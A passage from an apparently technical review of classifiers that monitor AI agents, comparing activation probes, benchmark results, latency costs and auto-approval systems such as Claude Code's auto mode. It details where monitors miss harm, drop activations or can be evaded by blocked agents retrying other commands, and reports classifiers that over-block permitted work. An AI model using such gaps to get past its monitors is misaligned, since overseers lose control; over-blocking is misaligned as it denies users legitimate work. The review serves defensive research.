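| GLM-5.3 Flash, prompted | 60.6% | 5.1% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompted | 52.0% | 3.5% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The headline figures are 93.1% for the probe and 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot AI. The gap is partly due to the probe also flagging more harmless chunks. But over the same range of false-positive rates, the probe's average recall was 78%, compared with 58% for Kimi K3, so most of its advantage on this test is real.

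The stricter setting is a better guide for a classifier that blocks actions. In that setting, the probe caught 65% of harmful chunks overall, including 62% of those in the agent's own behaviour and 71% of those in users' requests.

The classifier was set to flag 5% of harmless trajectories, but it flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks. The rates differ because the 5% limit applies only to trajectories with no harm in them. Based on the published rates, about 96% of the wrongly flagged chunks were in trajectories that contained harm somewhere else. Some of those flags are probably due to labelling errors, and others may occur because the classifier's memory decays slowly.

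The comparison with language models also favours the probe because the same judge labelled the training and test data, giving the probe a million examples of that judge's decisions. The language models had only the written policy, with one call per chunk and little reasoning, and might have done better if trained on the same labels. The experiment shows that a small classifier trained for a specific task can beat large models that were not trained for it, but it does not establish that activations are better evidence than text.

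For whole trajectories, the gap nearly disappeared at the 5% setting, where the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful trajectories and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. A trajectory often contains several harmful chunks, and a classifier needs to catch only one of them. The gap was larger at the 1% setting, where the probe flagged 80.2% and Kimi K3 flagged 64.9%.

Another test used short requests outside an agent session: 1,000 harmful ones and 750 harmless ones about computer security. The three language models had slightly better average recall at false-positive rates up to 10%, with 77% to 80% compared with 75% for the probe. The probe had the highest full AUC, 0.962.

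Alfano and colleagues also replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and another 24 during it, and missed the other 87. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone trying to evade it.

### Labels for chunks or for whole trajectories

Chunk labels take many more calls to a language model than a single label for each trajectory. To find out what they add, Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of identical probes, one on each kind of label. This table shows the scores from one pair, converted into average recall at false-positive rates up to 10%.

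| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful agent behaviour | Harmful trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks | 81% | 74% | 90% |
| Whole trajectories | 32% | 27% | 92% |

Two other pairs, trained with different learning rates, showed the same pattern. The training objective explains most of it. With trajectory labels, a probe has to score high somewhere in a harmful trajectory and low everywhere in a harmless one. Nothing penalises it for scoring high on the harmless parts of a harmful trajectory, so it doesn't learn where the harm is.

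A developer who only wants to select finished sessions for review could therefore use the simpler labels and get slightly better results. But a classifier used to allow or block the next command must distinguish a harmful step from the harmless ones around it.

It also needs to react in time. At the 5% setting, the probe's first alert in the 2,828 harmful trajectories came at these points:

| First alert | Trajectories | Share |
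|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The probe flagged 94% of harmful trajectories, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. Some of the 279 early alerts may be false alarms that happened to come before real harm. An alert within a chunk could come before or after the command that does the damage. A late alert can still come in time if the first harmful chunk is the user's request, because the probe can miss the request and then flag the agent's reasoning before any command runs.

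### From ten chunks to a million

To measure how much the labels helped, Alfano and colleagues trained probes on sets ranging from ten chunks to the full million, with each set contained in the next. With 10,000 chunks, the probe with memory and the one without performed about equally well. As the sets grew further, the probe with memory improved more than the other at locating harm. Its performance was still rising at a million chunks.

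This makes sense because a probe without memory only has to learn what harmful text looks like at a single token. A probe with memory also has to learn what to remember and when to forget it, which takes examples of many different sequences of events. A developer with fewer than 10,000 labelled chunks would probably gain little from adding memory.

The results for small training sets slightly overstate how well the probes would do in practice, because the researchers chose the best version of each probe using 1,597 labelled validation trajectories, even when the training set had ten chunks. A developer with so few labels couldn't do that. The researchers also sampled whole trajectories, so 10,000 chunks come from only about 500 sessions, and chunks from the same session tend to be alike.

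Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available exchanges. Several factors could explain the difference. A linear probe has no memory to train, its labels covered whole exchanges, and its task was to recognise dangerous requests rather than locate harm in a long session. A quarter of Anthropic's exchanges may also have been a very large dataset. The two results don't conflict, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and neither result gives a general rule for how many labels a probe needs. Probes that learned to detect spam from fewer than ten positive examples had a much simpler distinction to learn.

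### Synthetic sessions were easier than real ones

The kind of data mattered at least as much as the amount. The table shows the probe's results for whole trajectories from each source, with the same thresholds for every source. Gray Swan and Handshake are the two vendors.

| Source | Harmful caught, 1% setting | Harmless flagged, 1% setting | Harmful caught, 5% setting | Harmless flagged, 5% setting |
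|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

The probe missed more harm and raised more false alarms on deployment data than on synthetic data, so moving the threshold can't bring both error rates down to their synthetic levels. At the 1% setting, it missed 27% of harmful trajectories from deployment, while a developer who had tested only on synthetic trajectories would have expected it to miss 8%.

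Training on varied sources greatly improved recall on deployment and vendor data. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on about 325,000 synthetic chunks and another on about 316,000 chunks from all sources. On deployment and vendor data, average recall for chunks at false-positive rates up to 10% was 43% for the first probe and 69% for the second. On synthetic data, the second probe's recall was only about one point lower. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* likewise concludes that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable design.

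Simulated tool results did little harm by comparison. In the synthetic campaign, some agents ran their commands in isolated containers, while others received results invented by a language model. When tested on sessions with real execution, probes trained on invented results did almost as well as probes trained on real ones. The synthetic campaign probably lacked the range of tasks and users found in deployment, so a few hundred recorded sessions are worth labelling even for a team with a good simulator.

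The false-positive rates are probably higher than a developer would see in ordinary use, because the researchers calibrated the probe on harmless trajectories chosen to be challenging. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged three at the 1% setting, a rate of 0.09% (Wilson interval 0.03% to 0.27%). If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 72.7% of those, about 45% of the sessions it flagged would be harmful at that rate, and about 5% at the 1.3% false-positive rate measured on deployment data.

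### Why a small probe still causes delay

The Iris Cyber Probe needs about 688,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam needs roughly 46 billion, so the probe adds about 0.0015%.

The measured delay is much larger. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 processors with recorded agent workloads. The system released each token only after its score had arrived. They tested the probe on one of the four processors that also ran Beam, and then on a fifth processor of its own. These are the results with 64 simultaneous users:

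| Setup | Output lost | Output per processor, relative to no probe | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 100% | 3.16 s |
| Probe shares a processor | 4.8% | 95% | 3.72 s |
| Probe has its own processor | 0.6% | 80% | 3.50 s |

Sharing a processor also raised the median time to the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The dedicated processor almost eliminated the loss of output, but the system then used five processors instead of four, so each produced about a fifth less on average. Unless one dedicated processor can serve several copies of the model, sharing makes better use of the hardware. Responses took 18% longer with a shared processor and 11% longer with a dedicated one.

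Arithmetic is only a small part of the time a probe takes. The system also has to collect the right activations, move them to where the probe runs, start the calculation and return the score. A graphics processor takes some time to start even a small calculation. When the model generates text one token at a time, little other work can run during these waits, so they add to the delay. At a million billion operations per second, the probe's arithmetic for one token would take less than a nanosecond. But if the other steps took half a millisecond and the model produced a token every ten milliseconds, the probe would still slow generation by 5%.

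Collecting the activations is also difficult because a server saves time by processing tokens from many users in one batch, and the mixture changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that works out which user and position each row of activations belongs to. Some models store the activations in two parts that the library has to add together. If it took only the first part, the probe would receive different numbers from those it was trained on, and its scores could be meaningless without any error message.

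Software for this is still scarce. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, and lists size and complex architecture among the difficulties. In October 2026, Goodfire reported on cyber monitors it had trained and deployed on Kimi K3. According to Alfano and colleagues, that report describes how to build a probe into the software that runs the model, but Goodfire hasn't openly released the code.

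### Making the model wait, or letting it continue

Khatri's library can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe pauses generation until it returns a result, so it can stop a response before the next token. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations in a queue and processes them while the model continues generating.

For inline probes, the added time per token is approximately:

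delay = Σ *m* × (*t*(copy) + *t*(probe))

The sum runs over the probes. For each one, *m* is the number of activation vectors it receives per token, and the two times are how long it takes to copy and to score one vector. Khatri measured the added time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop without a graphics processor. Eight small neural-network probes took about 0.16 milliseconds each, adding 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds, or 2.7%. If the same probes ran beside a model that took ten milliseconds per token, they would add 13%. The probes might also run faster on a graphics processor, but Khatri didn't test this.

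An operator can limit the wait and choose whether the response stops or continues if the verdict is late. On a busy server, waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the batch. After five failures in a row, the library logs a warning and returns the probe to the default mode. As Khatri describes it, that mode waits as long as the probe takes, so a slow probe could then cause longer delays than before.

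An asynchronous probe that can't keep up with the model either misses activations or delays the text. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. When the library discarded activations from a full queue, the text arrived on time, but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations. When the model had to wait for space in the queue, the probe processed all of them, but the median time to the last token rose from 3 to 6 seconds.

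Discarding activations is especially risky for a probe with memory. The lost tokens might include the harmful command, or the earlier request that shows why a later command is harmful. A probe trained on complete sessions would also have to score later tokens using a memory that lacks the discarded ones. None of these experiments tested that.

In Alfano and colleagues' benchmark, the system held each token until the probe had scored it. This isn't necessary for an agent's tool calls, because an asynchronous probe can score the text as the model writes it. The system then has to wait only for the last score before it runs the command.

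## Benchmark comparisons of classifiers for agent actions

Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on their own sessions and labels, so its recall does not show how it would rank against another team's classifier. A public benchmark tests every classifier on the same cases, but the rankings are still unreliable, partly because the usual score, F1, can be high even when a classifier blocks many harmless actions. One classifier has an F1 of 0.90 on a set of agent actions where it flagged almost half of the harmless ones. Another scored 0.93 on a benchmark in its developers' paper but about 0.70 on the same benchmark in two later papers.

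### Where the cases and labels come from

ATBench, the test set that accompanies *AgentDoG*, has 500 generated trajectories, half of them unsafe. For each one, the generator selects one of eight sources of risk, one of 14 ways to fail and one of ten kinds of harm, and sets in advance whether the agent will handle the risk safely. Language models then write the request, the agent's actions and the tool results. This covers rare harms evenly, but the agent's mistakes are invented by a language model to fit the selected categories.

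TS-Bench, the benchmark in *ToolSafe*, uses agents that chose their own actions in test environments. Its 7,188 test steps come from tasks in three older benchmarks. AgentHarm has harmful and harmless requests, while Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo add an attacker's instructions to ordinary tasks. The labels follow fixed rules:

| Source | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
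| AgentHarm | Calls to tools that experts marked as harmful | Other calls for a harmful request | Calls for a harmless request |
| ASB | Calls to aggressive attack tools | Calls to milder attack tools | Calls to normal tools |
| AgentDojo | Calls that serve the attacker's task and change something | None | Calls that serve the user's task |

For AgentDojo, the researchers left out calls that served the attacker's task but changed nothing, because their effect was ambiguous. Rules like this take little work to apply, and anyone can check them. But they depend mainly on which tool the agent calls and whose task the call serves, so the resulting labels hardly test whether a classifier can tell how far the user's permission extends.

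Both benchmarks can count an agent's behaviour as safe even when an attack is present. In one ATBench case, a request to look up and publish a trading signal for a company's shares also contains an instruction to publish an unsupported fraud claim instead. The agent publishes only the real signal, so the trajectory is safe. A classifier that looks for signs of an attack would wrongly label it unsafe. Zheng and colleagues therefore had their classifier, StepGuard, report separately whether a source of risk was present and whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe. Even so, in 79 of StepGuard's 307 false positives, the agent had handled something suspicious safely.

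Benchmark comparisons also depend on whether classifiers are scored on single steps or whole trajectories. In a TS-Bench session, an agent first calls a tool planted by an attacker and then looks up relationship advice, as the user had asked. The second step is safe, but the trajectory is unsafe, so a classifier that answers "unsafe" at the second step is correct only if it is scored on the trajectory.

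### Equal F1 scores, different false alarms

In terms of counts, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful cases flagged, *FP* the number of harmless cases flagged and *FN* the number of harmful cases missed. The F1 formula ignores the harmless cases that a classifier correctly lets through. If half the cases are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667. The general language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.663 on ATBench by flagging almost every case, with a recall of 99.2% and an accuracy of 49.6%.

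In this invented example, two classifiers judge 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions:

| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 800 | 10 | 0.884 |
| Classifier B | 960 | 212 | 0.884 |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, A would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million actions, and B about 212,000. If the developer can accept a false-positive rate of 1%, A already meets that limit with a recall of 80%. B needs a higher threshold, and its recall might then be 45% or 75%. The F1 score doesn't show which, because it measures performance at only one threshold.

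### AgentDoG on its own benchmark and on others

AgentDoG's training data came from the same kind of pipeline as ATBench. The pipeline generated over 100,000 trajectories using about 10,000 different tools, and quality checks kept about 52% of its output. AgentDoG has three versions, each fine-tuned from a general model, and the one based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best overall. The other two test sets, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, are older collections of agent sessions.

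| Classifier | R-Judge F1 | ASSE-Safety F1 | ATBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 0.676 | 0.481 | 0.579 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 0.927 | 0.812 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.918 | 0.782 | 0.907 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.195 |

The gain over the base model is large on all three benchmarks. ATBench is the most favourable test because the same generator produced its trajectories and the training data, although the two sets share no tools. Even on ATBench, the published precision and recall imply that AgentDoG flagged about 25 of the 250 safe trajectories, a false-positive rate of 10%.

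Versions of AgentDoG trained for diagnosis also label the source of risk, the kind of harm and the failure mode in an unsafe trajectory. The version based on Qwen3-4B got these right 82%, 58% and 32% of the time, compared with 42%, 31% and 20% for GPT-5.2. AgentDoG's source label could help a reviewer sort flagged sessions, but its failure mode label is wrong too often to rely on.

Two other teams later tested AgentDoG on ATBench and measured F1 scores of 0.688 and 0.711. Zheng and colleagues measured the lower score, using a version of ATBench with 1,000 trajectories instead of 500. In the other team's test, GPT-5.2 scored 0.665, down from 0.907, which is about as large a drop as AgentDoG's. A harder test set or different prompts would explain both drops. But GPT-5.2 was one of the four models that labelled the original 500 trajectories, which probably raised its 0.907.

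### TS-Guard: 2,193 labelled steps

*ToolSafe* presents TS-Guard, a classifier that judges one proposed tool call at a time. It is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 2,193 labelled steps, 1,520 of them from ASB. For each step, the model writes a short analysis and then answers three questions: whether the user's request is malicious, whether the action is linked to an attack, and how unsafe the action is. Each correct answer earns a third of the reward in reinforcement learning. Training on all three questions gave a higher F1 and fewer false positives than training on the last one alone.

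The false-positive rates in this table follow from the published accuracy, recall and case counts. "Controversial" steps count as harmful.

| Test steps from | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.902 | 97.0% | 46% |
| ASB | 0.948 | 93.9% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 0.862 | 89.5% | 7% |

On AgentHarm, TS-Guard flagged about 95 of the 206 harmless steps. Its F1 is still high because 72% of the steps in that test count as harmful, so a classifier that flagged every step would score 0.836. TS-Guard did much better on ASB, but most of its training steps came from ASB too, although they covered different fields of work. About half of ASB's attack tools also have names or descriptions that reveal their purpose.

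TS-Guard has a middle rating, and treating it as "safe" changes the results substantially. On AgentDojo, recall falls from 89% to 53% if only the top rating counts as a flag, even though no step there has a controversial label. A developer who adopts the classifier also has to decide whether the middle rating counts as a flag.

### StepGuard and the gap between trajectories and steps

Zheng and colleagues built StepGuard's training data around single decisions. Their generator writes a trajectory that turns unsafe at a known step, then goes back to that step and writes two other continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless trajectory uses the same tools. The classifier therefore can't rely on the tool's name or on how the session began. In the batch they report figures for, their filters kept 31% of the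 generated groups of trajectories.

The final training set has 7,000 examples, with equal numbers of steps and trajectories, and of safe and unsafe cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct first learned from 3,000 of them by imitation. It then flagged 31% of safe cases, so the second round, which used reinforcement learning on the other 4,000, gave extra weight to whichever class had lower accuracy:

weight = 1 + *λ* × gap

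The gap is how far the difference between the two accuracies exceeds a chosen target, and *λ* is 2. With a target of zero and accuracies of 70% on safe cases and 85% on unsafe ones, updates from safe cases would count 1.3 times as much. Compared with reinforcement learning without this weight, the method cut the false-positive rate from 24.7% to 21.6%. F1 barely reflected this improvement, rising from 0.819 to 0.821. When the classifier guarded a working agent on AgentDojo, the agent completed 90.7% of its harmless tasks instead of 85.3%.

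The table gives F1 scores from the main comparison, which leaves out TS-Bench's controversial steps. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier for prompts and responses.

| Classifier | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSE-Security | AgentDojo steps | AgentHarm steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.323 | 0.729 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 0.659 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 0.688 | 0.900 | 0.745 | 0.556 | 0.666 |
| TS-Guard | 0.218 | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
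| Llama Guard 3 | 0.164 | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.261 | 0.823 |
| StepGuard | 0.712 | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.698 | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.764 |

AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B has a higher average F1 than its base model on trajectories (0.778 compared with 0.633) but a lower one on steps (0.611 compared with 0.692). Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower step score to over-blocking. AgentDoG flagged 98.8% of unsafe actions but let through only 26.5% of safe ones.

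AgentDoG may flag so many safe steps partly because it learned to flag a session if anything in it was unsafe, so it would flag a safe step that follows a harmful one. This can't fully explain the false alarms, because every safe step in the AgentHarm test comes from a harmless request, and AgentDoG's scores imply that it flagged roughly 195 of those 206 steps. It may also wrongly flag sessions that stop halfway because it was trained on complete ones.

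The StepGuard paper gives conflicting results on whether training made AgentDoG worse than its base model at judging steps. One table ranks AgentDoG below the base model, but a second, apparently for the same steps, gives AgentDoG an F1 of 0.586 and the base model 0.358. A different prompt might explain the difference. The over-blocking is more certain because it appears in both tables.

Llama Guard 3 did best on the AgentHarm steps and poorly everywhere else. The harm in AgentHarm lies in the user's request, and classifiers like Llama Guard 3 learn to recognise harmful requests. When Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of such requests to StepGuard's training data, its F1 on the AgentHarm steps rose by 0.078 and its F1 on AgentDojo fell by only 0.002. A small team may therefore gain more from 1,000 examples of a kind of harm missing from its training data than from 1,000 more of the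 kinds already covered.

The most independent test used 100 hand-checked session recordings from Nvidia. StepGuard classified 82 correctly, AgentDoG 57 and TS-Guard 56. StepGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe sessions but also flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for StepGuard's accuracy runs from 73% to 88%. TS-Guard was at a disadvantage because it classifies individual steps rather than whole sessions.

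### Two designs built for speed

StepGuard and TS-Guard write an explanation before each verdict, which takes time. Two other designs use small recurrent networks that write nothing.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained such a network on 5,752 normal trajectories and no harmful ones. Training has two goals:

loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss falls when the network's vector for a task is closer to the vector for that task's trajectory than to the vectors for other tasks' trajectories. The reconstruction loss falls when the network can compress a trajectory's steps into 128 numbers and accurately rebuild the steps from them. A trajectory counts as abnormal if it doesn't fit its task or if the network rebuilds it badly. On validation data, training with only one of the losses gave an F1 of 0.75 or 0.82, depending on the loss, and training with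 both gave 0.92.

The network had F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two test sets where GPT-5 had inserted wrong steps into normal trajectories. The published rates imply that it flagged about 5% of normal trajectories. Each check takes 32 milliseconds. Advani also reports recall of 86% and 92% on two outside collections, but those contain only failures, so a detector that flagged any unfamiliar format as abnormal would do just as well.

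The larger problem is that this kind of detector flags steps that are abnormal, whether or not they are harmful. For example, one of the steps GPT-5 inserted closes a music app in the middle of a music task, which is abnormal but harmless. The detector would also probably let an agent told to "clean up old branches" delete them from the shared server, because deleting old branches is an ordinary way to carry out that instruction.

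Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, did use harmful examples, and tried to predict where a session is heading. A frozen language model turns the text into vectors. The recurrent network keeps a summary of the session, predicts how the summary would change if the proposed action ran, and calculates two scores from that prediction. One estimates whether the action itself is hazardous. The other estimates whether a hazard is coming, and its training target fades with distance:

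target = exp(−(*d* − 1)/*ρ*)

Here *d* is the number of steps until the first hazardous one, and *ρ* controls how fast the target falls as *d* increases. If *ρ* is 2, the target is 1 at the step just before the hazard and 0.37 three steps before it. The target is zero beyond a fixed number of steps.

Lin and colleagues measured how often the first intervention came before the first hazardous step. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up gradually, this happened in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, with an average lead of 3.6 steps. On ASSE-Security, where the hazards are mostly immediate, it happened in 34.8%. SafetyDrift also supplied the training data. The percentages suggest that SafetyDrift's test set had only 27 unsafe trajectories, in which case 96.3% is 26 of 27, with a Wilson interval of 82% to 99%.

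Like the timing measures for chat responses, this measure gives credit for early stops whether or not they are justified. A version of DreamGuard trained without the first stage intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe ASSE-Security trajectories, almost twice the usual share, but it also flagged 92.0% of the safe ones, compared with 9.8% for the full system.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds on safe SafetyDrift sessions and kept them for the other tests. The false-positive rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift, 13.6% on ASB and 29.4% on AgentDojo. A developer adopting the system would first need to reset its thresholds on their own sessions.

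### The same harm in different formats

Most classifiers in these comparisons do well only on the format they trained on. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. They had a language model rewrite each prompt or response as a longer conversation, a single-agent session and a multi-agent session. They then trained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on all the formats, with an extra loss that pulls together the vectors for different versions of the same case. The resulting classifier, UniGuard-0.6B, is unrelated to the UniGuard system that DynamoAI presented in 2025.

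The table gives F1 scores. The first two columns each show an average over four test sets, and the last two benchmarks test whether a classifier can detect violations of a written policy.

| Classifier | Prompts | Responses | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.567 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.749 |
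| AgentDoG-4B | – | – | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.659 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | – | – | 0.071 | 0.876 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | – | – | 0.665 | 0.818 | 0.769 |

The new training barely lowered scores on prompts and responses and raised them on everything else. But UniGuard's score of 0.664 on ATBench is hard to interpret. If half of the trajectories were unsafe, as in the original version of the benchmark, flagging everything would score 0.667. Pham and colleagues don't give false-positive rates in their main comparison, so UniGuard could be a fairly good classifier with balanced errors or a poor one that flags far too much.

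The original Qwen3Guard's very low score is also hard to interpret. When the AgentDoG team tested a version of the model on ATBench, it caught only 27 of 250 unsafe trajectories but raised no false alarms. A lower threshold might have caught many more. Older classifiers may appear to fail on agent sessions partly because their thresholds are too high, and measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show whether this is the case.

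On ATBench, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 8 percentage points for UniGuard and 49 for its predecessor, Qwen3Guard-0.6B. The smaller gap would help in a cascade, where the first classifier's confidence determines which cases it passes on.

### Why published delays are hard to compare

| Classifier | Time per check | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 16–34 ms | Averages on four test sets, no written output |
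| Trajectory Guard | 32 ms | Nvidia T4 graphics processor, no written output |
| Trajectory Guard | 161 ms | Ordinary processor, no written output |
| StepGuard | 600 ms | About 196 tokens of output |
| TS-Guard, timed by Zheng and colleagues | 916 ms | About 222 tokens of output |
| TS-Guard, timed by its developers | 1,360 ms | Nvidia H20 graphics processors |

TS-Guard took about 50% longer in its developers' test than in the later one. Different hardware, software or sessions could each explain this. In Advani's comparison, such differences can understate or overstate Trajectory Guard's speed advantage. Trajectory Guard ran on a T4 while one competitor ran on a much faster A100, which understates the advantage. The other competitors were language models accessed through their providers' servers, so their times of 557 to 735 milliseconds also depend on the network and on how busy those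 servers were.

Input length affects how long a check takes, even on one team's equipment. Lin and colleagues timed Llama Guard 4 at 0.13 seconds per check on SafetyDrift and 0.45 seconds on AgentDojo, probably because the AgentDojo sessions contain more text. Output length matters more for classifiers that write explanations. StepGuard takes about 3 milliseconds per output token, so it probably spends most of its 600 milliseconds writing the explanation.

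Batching, as with LR-Guard, lowers the average time per check but not the wait for a verdict. The slowest checks can also take much longer than the average. ToolSafe had Qwen3-8B judge its test steps, and the model wrote 615 tokens on average and 2,022 at most, so its slowest check probably took more than three times the mean. A time limit based on the mean would cut off many verdicts.

Classifiers can differ more in the delay they add per task than in the delay they add per check. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, an older classifier called ShieldAgent-THU took 1.5 times as long as StepGuard per check but 2.1 times as long per task (5.25 seconds compared with 2.53). The agent made 5.9 checked calls per task with ShieldAgent-THU and 4.2 with StepGuard. ShieldAgent-THU blocks more than half of safe actions, so the agent probably made the extra calls while trying alternatives to the blocked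 actions.

### What to settle before a comparison

Testers can avoid most of these problems if they make the following choices before they see any scores:

1. They choose the unit and write down the label rules, including how to treat resisted attacks, controversial actions and safe steps that follow a harmful one. For classifiers with a middle rating, Zheng and colleagues tried counting it as safe and as unsafe, then reported whichever scored better. That favours those classifiers over ones with only two ratings.
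2. They fix the version of each test set and the prompt for each classifier.
3. They choose a false-positive rate, set every threshold on harmless sessions outside the test, and report recall at that rate for each source of data. A model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can still have a threshold, because testers can use the probability it gives to the word "unsafe".
4. They run every classifier on the same hardware with the same inputs and number of simultaneous requests. They time each check from the moment the action is ready until the verdict arrives, and report the median and the 99th percentile.
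5. They set a time limit and decide whether the system fails open or closed, so that late verdicts count in the error rates.

The test also needs enough harmless cases. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag only two or three of ATBench's original 250 safe trajectories, which is far too few to rank classifiers at that rate.

### What the agent does after a block

A static test replays recorded sessions, so the next step is the same whether or not the classifier blocks the current one. In real use, a blocked agent might ask the user, give up, or try the same thing with a different command. These responses don't affect the classifier's F1 score on a static test, but they partly determine how much harm gets through and how much work gets done.

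A classifier's recall on recorded steps can be a poor predictor of how well it protects a running agent. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ShieldAgent-THU flagged 96.4% of unsafe recorded steps, while TS-Guard flagged 74.7%. When each guarded the same working agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time with ShieldAgent-THU and 6.2% of the time with TS-Guard. Without a classifier, they succeeded 25.1% of the time.

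The ToolSafe researchers tested two responses to a flag, both with TS-Guard as the classifier. One ends the session. The other sends TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and lets it continue. These are the results on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o:

| Response to a flag | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the session | 1.0% | 20.8% |
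| Explain the problem and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback doubled the number of completed tasks compared with ending the session, and attacks were almost as rare. This comparison is imperfect because the system that ended sessions also had a separate input filter. The agent also completed more tasks with feedback than with no classifier, because without protection it often abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker's. With an agent based on the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, feedback raised task completion from 36.5% to 42.7%, about the same as with no classifier.

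The content of the feedback also mattered. On ASB, attacks against the Qwen2.5-14B agent succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26.0% of the time when it received only the safety rating. So although writing the explanation makes TS-Guard slow, it helps the agent after an action is blocked. A system might keep this benefit and run faster by giving the verdict first and explaining only blocked actions, though TS-Guard is trained to reason before it decides.

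When StepGuard blocks an action, it sends the agent a general message asking it to reconsider, without giving reasons. This may be less helpful to an honest agent than an explanation, but it also reveals less to an agent trying to get around the block.

Live tests can also show how much blocking disrupts harmless work. On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent-THU reduced the agent's score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, the lowest of any classifier that Zheng and colleagues tested. However, the agent completed only 18.7% of its harmless tasks, compared with 70.9% without a classifier. With StepGuard, the harmful behaviour score was slightly higher, at 3.4, but the agent completed 52.8% of the harmless tasks.

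## Observation of deployed systems that approve agent actions

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can both let a language model decide whether to approve an action instead of asking the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, appeared in March 2026, and OpenAI's, Auto-review, followed in April. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Both systems have many real users, unlike the classifiers in most benchmark comparisons, but most of the published error rates come from the companies themselves.

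### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent searches the project, edits a file and then proposes the command that deletes branches on the shared server. As Anthropic described auto mode in March, the three calls go through it like this:

1. The search runs immediately, because a fixed list exempts tools that can't change anything. Users can exempt narrow commands too, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command.
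2. The edit also runs without a check, because it stays inside the project folder, where the user can review it through version control.
3. The delete command goes to the classifier, as do other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier first answers with a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If that answer is "block", the classifier reads the same input again, reasons in writing and gives a final verdict.

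The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second check reuses most of the computation from the first. Edits to project files are generally exempt from the classifier, but according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits to Git's own data, shell start-up files and most of Claude Code's settings go to the classifier even inside the project.

The classifier is a prompted language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and later Sonnet 5 by default, so Anthropic needs labelled examples only for tuning and testing. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes hard and soft blocking rules. A hard rule, such as the one against sending data to outsiders, applies whatever the user asks for. A soft rule stops applying if the user names the exact action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes default rules that include a soft rule against deleting remote branches.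 A request to "clean up old branches" would not lift that block, because it does not name the deletion of remote branches.

### What the classifier doesn't read

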